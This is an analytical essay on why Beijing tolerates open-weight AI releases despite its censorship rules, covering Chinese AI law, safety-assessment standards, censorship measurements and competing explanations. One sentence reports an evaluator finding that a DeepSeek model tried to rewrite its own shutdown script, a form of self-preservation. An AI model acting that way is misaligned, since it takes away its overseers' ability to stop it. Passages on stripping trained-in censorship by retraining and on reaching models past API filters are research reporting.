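# How Western China analysts explain Beijing's tolerance of open-weight AI under censorship

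## Open weights, Chinese censorship and the analysts who study them

Chinese companies publish some of the world's most capable AI models with open weights, so anyone can download the models, alter them and run them on their own machines. Chinese law requires companies that offer AI to the public to keep politically forbidden content out of the answers. Open weights conflict with this requirement because a company can censor a chatbot on its own servers but cannot control copies that other people run. Western analysts of China, most of them at American universities, think tanks and newsletters, have tried to explain why Beijing tolerates open-weight releases, but they disagree about how serious the conflict is.

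### What publishing a model means

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine what text the model produces for a given input. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that brought this subject to wide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without relying on the company that made it.

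*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines a model as open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Users can then run it outside the developer's app or API (the interface through which other software sends queries to a model). The app, website and API make up the service layer, which is the only way most people use a model. A strictly open-source model would also include the training data and training code, which few companies anywhere release.

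A developer can attach a licence to open weights, but the terms are mostly commercial. DeepSeek-R1 came with the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a stricter licence. A business selling access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026).

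Developers cannot use a licence to recall weights they have published. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nobody can recall them, and that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Each download is a complete working copy that runs without connecting to the developer, so the developer has no record of its use. Users also publish their own variants, and Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Researchers have to use download counts, derivatives and the traffic of a few hosting services to infer how far a model has spread, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has complete data.

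In practice, private individuals can't afford to run the largest models themselves. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the hardware for running the most capable ones at full capacity costs millions of dollars. But companies can afford the hardware and rent out access to the models. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

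### A chatbot and a downloaded file

The Chinese state leaves much of the daily work of online censorship to companies, and it treats AI the same way. The main rule is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* summarizes them as forbidding content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a service to the public, a provider must also complete a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, a step usually called filing.

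Baidu's Ernie Bot, an early Chinese answer to ChatGPT, gave outsiders a first look at how a provider meets these demands. Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, tested it within a week of its public opening. When a conversation drifted towards a forbidden subject, the typing box disappeared and the user had to start a new chat. The site rejected a question about whether Taiwan should be independent. It also rejected one about why Hawaii is part of the United States, which suggests a fairly crude filter. Both controls appear to be parts of the website that Baidu could adjust without changing the model.

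Suppose a chatbot one evening describes the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown in a way the CAC would not accept. Every question passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can find the exchange. It can add the wording to a filter, rewrite the instructions the model receives with each query, or replace the model with a retrained one. By the next morning, every user has the corrected service and cannot opt out.

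Now suppose the same model gives the same answer while running from a downloaded file on a server in Berlin or Chengdu. The provider never learns of it. It can publish a corrected file, but people who have the old one don't have to install the new one, and they can modify the model to censor less. Perplexity, an American AI company, released a version of DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of the original and said it had removed the political censorship. On 31 October 2026, a company named Interpretic AI did the same with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

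DeepSeek now treats approval of its hosted service as separate from approval of its weights, under a policy of 3 December 2026 described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will retest a model without its server-side filters before publishing the weights, because the filters are not released with them. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. That test concerned safety rather than politics, but both kinds of filter run on the server.

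Some censorship remains when a model is downloaded. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek's censorship applies mainly to the official app and website, but that certain biases seem to come from training and are hard to remove. Webster also thinks Chinese models are released with some political discipline in their weights. Further training by users may undo it. Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, gave The Wire China the example of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Its developers had kept nudity out of the training data, so the model had practically no concept of it. Users then trained it on nude pictures and named the result Unstable Diffusion.

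### How the question arose

In 2023 few Western observers asked why Beijing allowed the release of strong models, because few expected China to have any. Baidu presented Ernie Bot that March with pre-recorded demonstrations, and its chief executive conceded on stage that it was "not perfect". Testers soon found that it refused questions about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, or told them to change the subject. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would probably keep China's models from coming close to ChatGPT. The economist Stephen Roach, in a column carried by interest.co.nz, wrote that censorship made China's future as an AI superpower a big "if".

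Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) explain the mechanism most fully in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. A language model follows the user's lead on any topic, and nobody understands its inner workings well enough to remove one subject neatly. They wrote that the methods for keeping a model off a subject work "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". Developers therefore have to give up some usefulness to avoid a subject reliably, and they expected Chinese companies to choose caution because a slip in China can have very serious consequences. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989. Draft rules of April 2023 would have gone further and made developers answer for the truth of their training data, a heavy burden in a field that scrapes its data from the web. They also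 pointed to China's dependence on American chips and foreign research, and concluded that China trailed by years, not months.

The South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* disputed the argument about censorship, saying that its proponents underrated models built for industry, AI's importance to Beijing and the ingenuity of Chinese firms.

DeepSeek, a little-known company from Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. The model matched leading American models at what the company said was a fraction of the cost. The following week Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in history. R1 was still censored. It did not answer questions about Tiananmen, and users of the app saw it write out its reasoning towards an answer and then delete the whole text.

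The forecasters of 2023 correctly expected Chinese models to refuse questions, but censorship was more precise than they had thought and did not make the models weak. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found a "functional balance" between control and quality, with the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Most paying customers ask that sort of question. A business wants its chatbot to track orders and cancel subscriptions, as the technology editor Carl Franzen told ChinaFile. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, objects that political censorship distorts the training data and so must make a model less reliable on other subjects too. She may be right, but the effect has not been large enough to keep Chinese models out of the front rank. By August 2026, Webster described the Silicon Valley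 consensus as a lag of roughly six months.

Chinese labs kept releasing open models after R1, and the models grew larger. Meinhardt and colleagues give the dates and sizes of the 2025 releases. Ding analyzed the release of DeepSeek V4 in his newsletter on 27 April 2026, and Fortune (2026) gives the model's size. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) is the source for K3.

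| Release of weights | Model | Developer | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | up to 235 billion |
| 11 July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion |
| 28 July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355 billion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion |

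Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API before returning to publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster attributes the Qwen 3.6 decision to business reasons, since Alibaba runs a large cloud service and benefits from drawing customers to it.

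K3 beat every rival in blind tests on a leaderboard for frontend coding. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Webster argues that calling the government's tolerance a puzzle assumes there was good reason to expect a ban. He compares it to the decades American political scientists spent asking why China had not become a democracy, when they could have studied its actual politics.

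### The analysts and their methods

The people who have written most usefully on this work from different material, which probably accounts for some of their disagreement.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a co-author of the 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, has translated and annotated Chinese writing on AI since 2018 in his newsletter, ChinAI. Its 361 issues up to June 2026 cover company strategy, safety tests, industry gossip and surveillance in universities. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said that the West persistently overestimates Chinese AI.

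DigiChina, a Stanford project edited by Graham Webster, has translated and explained Chinese laws and policy papers since 2017. It had translated the draft rules on generative AI into English by 12 April 2023. Close reading of such texts is the best guide to what the written rules require of companies, but it cannot show how strictly officials will enforce them.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, study how AI policy is made. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) traces a cycle since 2017 in which Chinese leaders lean towards growth or control depending on how strong they believe China's technology and economy are.

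The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, approaches the subject through strategy and export controls, above all the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It also keeps a library of Chinese texts with English translations beside the originals. In one of them, *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University consider what ChatGPT means for China's national security.

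ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, publishes interviews with people in the industry and tests of AI products. It published Zhang's session with Ernie and a November 2025 interview in which a product director at Z.ai explained the company's turn to open weights. Such interviews are rare first-hand evidence of motive, although company representatives will naturally give the motives that suit the company.

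The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington institute, publishes *China Brief*, a journal that relies on Party media and Chinese scholarship. Cheung and Wang, for instance, draw on the *People's Daily*, law journals and a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court, as well as an interview with an engineer at Z.ai. These sources are better evidence of which ideas circulate around the Party than of what its leaders have decided.

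These analysts differ on three questions. The first is whether legal censorship duties apply only to services built on a model or also to its weights, which would require a company to train the Party's line into the model before releasing it. The second is why Beijing allows open release, and how much of the explanation is policy rather than the companies' own interests. The third is whether Beijing will continue to allow it, which became an urgent question in October 2026, when the government proposed new export controls on AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, interpreted the draft as a warning that Beijing could stop the release of open models, though it was not doing so yet.

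## Do censorship duties stop at the service or reach the weights?

The Interim Measures regulate companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and uploading a file of weights does not in itself count as offering a service. In practice, the duties still affect the weights. A company has to complete a safety assessment before it launches a public chatbot, and the technical standard for that assessment applies to the model's output before filtering. A developer that wants to run a Chinese service therefore has to train much of the censorship into the model, and will probably leave it there when it publishes the weights.

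### The scope clause

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers anyone who offers the mainland Chinese public a service that generates text, pictures, sound, video or other material. It exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The accounting firm PwC suggests that the drafters listed these bodies so specifically because they wanted room for separate rules on them later. But the general rule already exempts anyone who provides AI to people other than the public, so PwC considers the wording imprecise. On its reading, whether the rules apply depends on who is offered the service.

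The other duties fall on the provider of a public service. Besides obeying the content rules, the provider must get its training data from lawful sources. The security assessment and filing apply only to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Offering a model through an API also counts as a service. On this reading, a developer that only published weights and ran no app or API in China would have no duties under the Measures. Few well-known Chinese developers are in that position, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all run services.

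The drafting history also supports the narrow reading. The April 2023 draft would have required a provider whose model produced illegal content to train the model further within three months to prevent a repeat. That rule would have applied directly to the weights, but the law blog Inside Privacy notes that the final version dropped it.

### The standard behind filing

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) sets out the assessment that companies submit when they file a service. TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. A national standard of the same name, GB/T 45654, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which all publish weights, helped draft the national standard.

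Both documents start with the training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes the political content the Interim Measures forbid, along with pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider samples again after collection and then filters everything it keeps. TC260-003 also prohibited training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, a clause that GB/T 45654 omits. The same agencies completed a companion standard in April 2025, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but its final text was not publicly available when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft.

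The finished model then faces several banks of test questions. The pass marks are the same in both documents.

| Material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, automated check | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
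| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | at most 5% refused |

The last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model needs acceptable answers on these topics.

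The 90% mark applies to the model without its filters. TC260-003 and the national standard, GB/T 45654, both define model-generated content as "original content that is directly output by the model", before any other processing. A keyword filter can therefore hide a bad answer from the public but cannot raise the score. TC260-003 listed the duty to refuse extreme questions among the measures for serving users, but GB/T 45654 lists it under the safety of model output.

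Companies may have some leeway in meeting these thresholds. TC260-003 lets a company do the assessment itself, and a company that fails an item can argue that another measure achieves the same effect. Filters might count as such a measure. The main text of GB/T 45654 sets the 90% threshold as a requirement, but the two refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods. CSET, which translated both documents, thinks it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

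The 2024 document also required providers that built on a third party's foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator. That gave developers a commercial reason to file, because Chinese customers could not otherwise build public services on their weights. The 2025 national standard contains no such clause, though the CAC may still insist on a filed model when it reviews a service.

GB/T 45654 adds rules for models that run on a phone or another device. Users must activate the service through official channels, and the provider must put a keyword filter and a safety log on the device and send updates whenever the device goes online. These requirements give the provider roughly the control it would have on its own servers, but only for a product it can update. Neither document has a rule for weights that a developer publishes for download.

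### Why developers leave the censorship in

A developer with a Chinese chatbot could publish the model it uses there or prepare a freer version for the outside world. Making both would take little extra work. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and used it to train a small Qwen model. After training with only 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also began to censor other topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Still, a developer could evidently publish a freer model and add most of the censorship for its own service later.

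Political caution probably explains more than cost does. A model's answer about Tiananmen is associated with its developer wherever the model runs, and the developer will need the CAC's cooperation for its next service. Chinese businesses also use open weights, and those that want to build public chatbots have to meet the same standard, so a model that already meets it saves them work. Material that the developer removed before training is also missing from every version of the model.

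### One model in three places

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou files a model, runs it in its own chatbot and publishes the same weights.

For the chatbot, the developer is the provider and has all the duties described above. It must also screen what users type and employ people to monitor the service. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set the number.

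If a bank in Chengdu downloads the weights so that its staff can summarize contracts, Article 2 of the Measures exempts it because the public has no access. The bank needs no filing and no political filter, though China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply. The developer has no duties under the Measures for what the model writes at the bank. If the bank later puts the model into a customer chatbot, the bank becomes a provider and takes on the content duties itself. It would also need security measures suited to the risk if the chatbot gave out financial information.

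A hosting company in Berlin rents the model to German businesses. It serves nobody in mainland China, so neither the host nor the developer has any duty under the Measures over the model's answers. The host would take on duties if it opened the service to the mainland public. GB/T 45654 defines a service without the words "within the People's Republic of China", which TC260-003 had included. The omission is unlikely to bring the Berlin host under Chinese law, because the scope of the Measures has not changed.

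The weights are the same in all three places. The bank's staff and the German customers get whatever the developer trained into the model, but not the developer's filters. If Beijing cares mainly about what its own public reads, it is fairly sensible to apply censorship duties only to public services in China, and Webster argues that such domestic controls are enough.

### Measuring the two layers

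Researchers can separate the filters from the model by asking it the same questions through different routes. In an early attempt in 2024, ChinaTalk compared four chatbots' versions on Hugging Face with their approved versions in China, using seven statements about politics and some open-ended questions. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen defended the right to mock national leaders, but on a Chinese platform it denied that free speech was universal. DeepSeek took the Party's side in both places. Yi, from the startup 01.AI, seemed uncensored on Hugging Face, the only place ChinaTalk tested it. The comparison was only suggestive, because ChinaTalk asked few questions and some models changed their answers when asked again.

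*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) provides a much cleaner comparison by accident. It tested models on questions about company reports, and Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". The same model answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through an intermediary. Eight of the rejected questions concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing sensitive. Three DeepSeek models, called through DeepSeek's API, rejected the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai. Rejections were rare, with only 18 in the final data out of 23,736 attempts on Chinese models, but they show a filter that reacts to words in the source document even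 when the question is about revenue. They also affected a researcher in Switzerland, so the companies do not limit their filters to the Chinese public.

Querying a model through an intermediary does not always avoid the filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 Max on Taiwan's sovereignty through OpenRouter and received server errors on sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter stopped the questions before they reached the model. Spörer also queried Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, and none of his financial questions were rejected. A researcher who wants to measure the weights alone has to run them on a computer the developer does not control.

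Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists when people run the model themselves. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%, which fits a standard that penalizes a model for refusing too much. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 topics. When the team translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

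Other weights from the same company censor less. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the 10,030 questions when it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. DeepSeek also released six small models trained on R1's answers, a process called distillation, and each censored 0.3% or less. The set included only questions that R1 had censored, so these percentages do not show how often the models censor in ordinary use.

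The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. Because the weights ran locally, TechRepublic attributes the pattern to the model rather than a filter. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The second evaluation used more questions, so the two models' scores are not comparable, but both models were more heavily censored in Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also used downloaded weights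 and warned that tests through an API could give different results. It examined safety refusals and did not report on political censorship.

Counting refusals alone would miss much of the censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) manually reviewed 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. Party propaganda framing appeared in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. Across newer open-weight Qwen models, refusals fell to zero while this kind of steering increased. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) varied the political features of otherwise identical requests, such as the country they concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than about a foreign or fictional place. The experiments could not separate the effects of filters from those of training, but the gap also appeared in open-weight models.

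Such tests show what a developer put into a model but not why. Developers may have censored the weights to meet the standard or out of extra caution, and some of the slant may come from Chinese web text that censors had already cleaned. The freer models are slightly better evidence of what the law requires. If it required political training in all published weights, it would be hard to explain why Yi seemed to answer freely on Hugging Face in 2024, unless regulators were not looking. Kimi's mild English answers are also evidence against such a requirement, since the 2025 standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports. But CAISI's score does not come from the Chinese test, and outsiders do not know whether Moonshot published the same version it filed. A CAC penalty against a developer for its weights alone would be far better evidence of a legal duty, but none of these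 studies reports one.

### Retraining by outsiders

Others can try to remove a developer's censorship by retraining the model. Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the retrained model and found no refusals or stock answers. The model also kept R1's performance on reasoning tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned.

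A model distilled from a censored one can also lack its censorship. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model had claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new one said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models. But its result agrees with the low rates in DeepSeek's own distilled models.

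The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, is less convinced, having found that supposedly uncensored versions of DeepSeek still repeat Party claims, such as that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". Both findings can be true, because Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock answers and could have missed a false claim inside an otherwise reasoned reply. Outsiders can remove the refusals fairly easily and check that they are gone, but they will have more trouble finding every slanted claim that remains.

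## Why Beijing allows open release

A Chinese company can satisfy the CAC with its chatbot and then publish weights that outsiders retrain within weeks. Webster points out that Beijing could certainly stop this, by law or informally, and infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Analysts have offered four explanations for this tolerance. Several can be true at once, since one is about how little open weights harm censorship and others are about who benefits from them.

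### Little threat to censorship

Webster thinks dissidents with open models are unlikely to provoke a ban. To use a model against the Party, someone has to run it, make it produce forbidden text and get that text to a large audience. The hardware for the best models is expensive, and developers train some political restrictions into the weights. Platforms with large Chinese audiences check users' identities and monitor posts, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to mobilize the public. Webster adds that discontent too widespread for the state to suppress would threaten the Party with or without AI.

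Singer and Sheehan argue that a stray chatbot answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen does far less damage than a viral social media post, because a chatbot answers one person at a time while a post can reach millions. They suggest that officials may have come to see language models this way since 2023. They also think Beijing has become more confident that it can control what the models write, and they cite the rise in filings from 64 services in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

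Webster's point about hardware applies only to large models. The larger version of DeepSeek V4 uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches New AI Model as Funding Rumors Spread* (2026), but a computer normally has to hold all of them in memory, which takes about 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 1.5 gigabytes. Meinhardt and colleagues note that developers publish versions of roughly that size that run on a phone without a server connection. DeepSeek's smallest distilled version of R1 is one such model. The distilled versions of R1 hardly censored at all when Naseh and colleagues tested them.

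A student in Chengdu could therefore run an almost uncensored model on an old laptop. It would know less than a large model and make more mistakes, but it could still write a leaflet. Cost and training do little to stop a determined user, so Webster's argument depends mostly on identity checks and surveillance. Those are probably enough to support it, because Chinese dissidents can already produce text but lack a safe way to reach an audience, which a model on a laptop does not give them.

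Beijing also has some control over where people get models. It restricts access to Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Alibaba runs a domestic alternative, ModelScope. A Chinese platform would presumably remove a retrained model if officials objected, so most people in China will find the official version more easily than an uncensored one.

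Webster bases his view on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts and does not name an official who gave this reason. His view would look wrong if people in China used local models to spread political material that the platforms could not trace, or if the CAC started punishing developers for what their published weights produce. Even if he is right, low risk gives Beijing no reason to welcome open release. He explains that by its benefits, including prestige, customers for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on American rivals' prices.

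### Swings between growth and control

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen their hold on technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The two analysts divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Beijing's view of its technology | Economy | AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
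| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer Interim Measures, delay to a general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI startups down almost 50% in early 2025 | Undecided |

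Western analysts' best evidence is the drafting of the Interim Measures. Chinese scholars proposed changes to the strict April 2023 draft, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the July version adopted many of the suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was the second signatory after the CAC, and signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

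Singer and Sheehan are less definite about what happens once China's leaders feel strong. In their account, confidence after R1 should lead to more control and a weak economy to less, and they had not seen the two conflict since 2017. They expect Beijing to be more willing to tighten control if the economy improves. Open models help a weak economy because adapting a free model costs a province far less than training one. Officials did impose some new controls in early 2025, but none restricted the publication of weights. Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, some of the company's staff reportedly surrendered their passports, and regulators adopted a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content.

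The four periods don't fit the theory perfectly. From 2017 to 2020 the economy grew steadily while Beijing believed its technology was behind, and policy was loose. That suggests technological confidence matters more than growth. If so, R1 should have brought restrictions, but Moonshot was still able to publish K3 eighteen months later. A defender of the theory could reply that Chinese leaders do not feel strong. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. But analysts then need a measure of confidence that does not depend on policy, because if they infer confidence from crackdowns, no event could prove the theory wrong. Continued open release during a strong economic recovery, with Chinese models level with the best American ones, would be good evidence against it.

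Webster sees a constant tension between openness and control, while Singer and Sheehan see policy swinging between them. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", then raised the need for security and controllability. Some observers concluded from the speech that China had committed itself to open weights, but the phrase about open source goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

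### Openness as strategy

Cheung and Wang think Beijing actively supports open weights as a calculated strategy. Chinese leaders include development and national sovereignty in their idea of security, so they may see a model as making the country more secure even if the state can't control it.

The argument begins with China's shortage of computing power. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although Luong also cites an estimate of $98 billion for China. A Chinese lab that cannot buy as many chips can publish its model and benefit from improvements that developers elsewhere make. It can also leave much of the work of serving users to companies with their own hardware.

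*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, rejects the explanation that labs publish their models because they lack the chips to serve users. It argues that if this were true, labs with few chips would publish and labs with many would sell access, yet Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business in China, publishes the most. The test is sensible, but the evidence is mixed. ByteDance is also a giant and keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max, and Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers cared more about API revenue. A large cloud business evidently gives a company reasons both to publish its models and to keep them closed.

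Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Cheung and Wang argue that publication lets every domestic chipmaker adapt its products to the leading models. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which chips from Huawei and Cambricon could run on the day it came out. But the chipmakers must have prepared for the model before its release, so they evidently did not depend on publication.

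CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei's statement that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor value chain by 2028. CSIS takes the prediction seriously and expects the state to keep supporting companies like DeepSeek even if growth stays weak. But Beijing could give the same support to a lab with closed models, so this is better evidence of a drive to make chips than of a policy of publishing weights.

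Having the weights helps the state in its own work. Government offices, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no provider can cut them off. The Chinese legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite point out that a closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave users dependent on the model's owner. Officials already use downloaded models this way. Meinhardt and colleagues mention a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had integrated their own versions of DeepSeek. But the state could presumably get a private copy from any Chinese lab without the lab releasing the weights publicly.

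China has to publish its models to gain influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai body through which China promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. The United States has no legal tool for stopping this. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and Washington rescinded it before it took effect.

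Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of OpenRouter traffic in which Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. It is less clear how much influence China gains from this growth. A government that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it after a dispute with Beijing, so open weights give China less leverage than a loan or a closed API would.

Luong adds manufacturing to the strategic argument. She describes two feedback loops. In the first, developers adapt a published model and release their versions, and labs learn from each other's work. In the second, manufacturers run small models on cheap hardware and use data from their production lines to make better models. American export controls restrict the advanced chips used in training but do little to limit this use in factories. The second loop is more speculative, because factories own their data and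 it may never reach the lab that published the original model.

Luong describes China's release of open models as state-directed, but she does not settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity. She links state support to the rise in Chinese open models from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. American open models also rose, from 213 to 622, so Beijing's support is not the only possible cause of China's increase.

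Official enthusiasm for open source is older than the current models. Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source* describes Beijing moving from ambivalence and occasional hostility to full embrace. The strategic explanation for allowing open release still lacks evidence that leaders weighed the benefits of publishing strong language models before companies began doing it. It would also be weakened if Beijing strictly limited publication while China was still short of chips and gaining users abroad, because Beijing would be giving up the advantages that supposedly explain its policy.

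### The companies' own reasons

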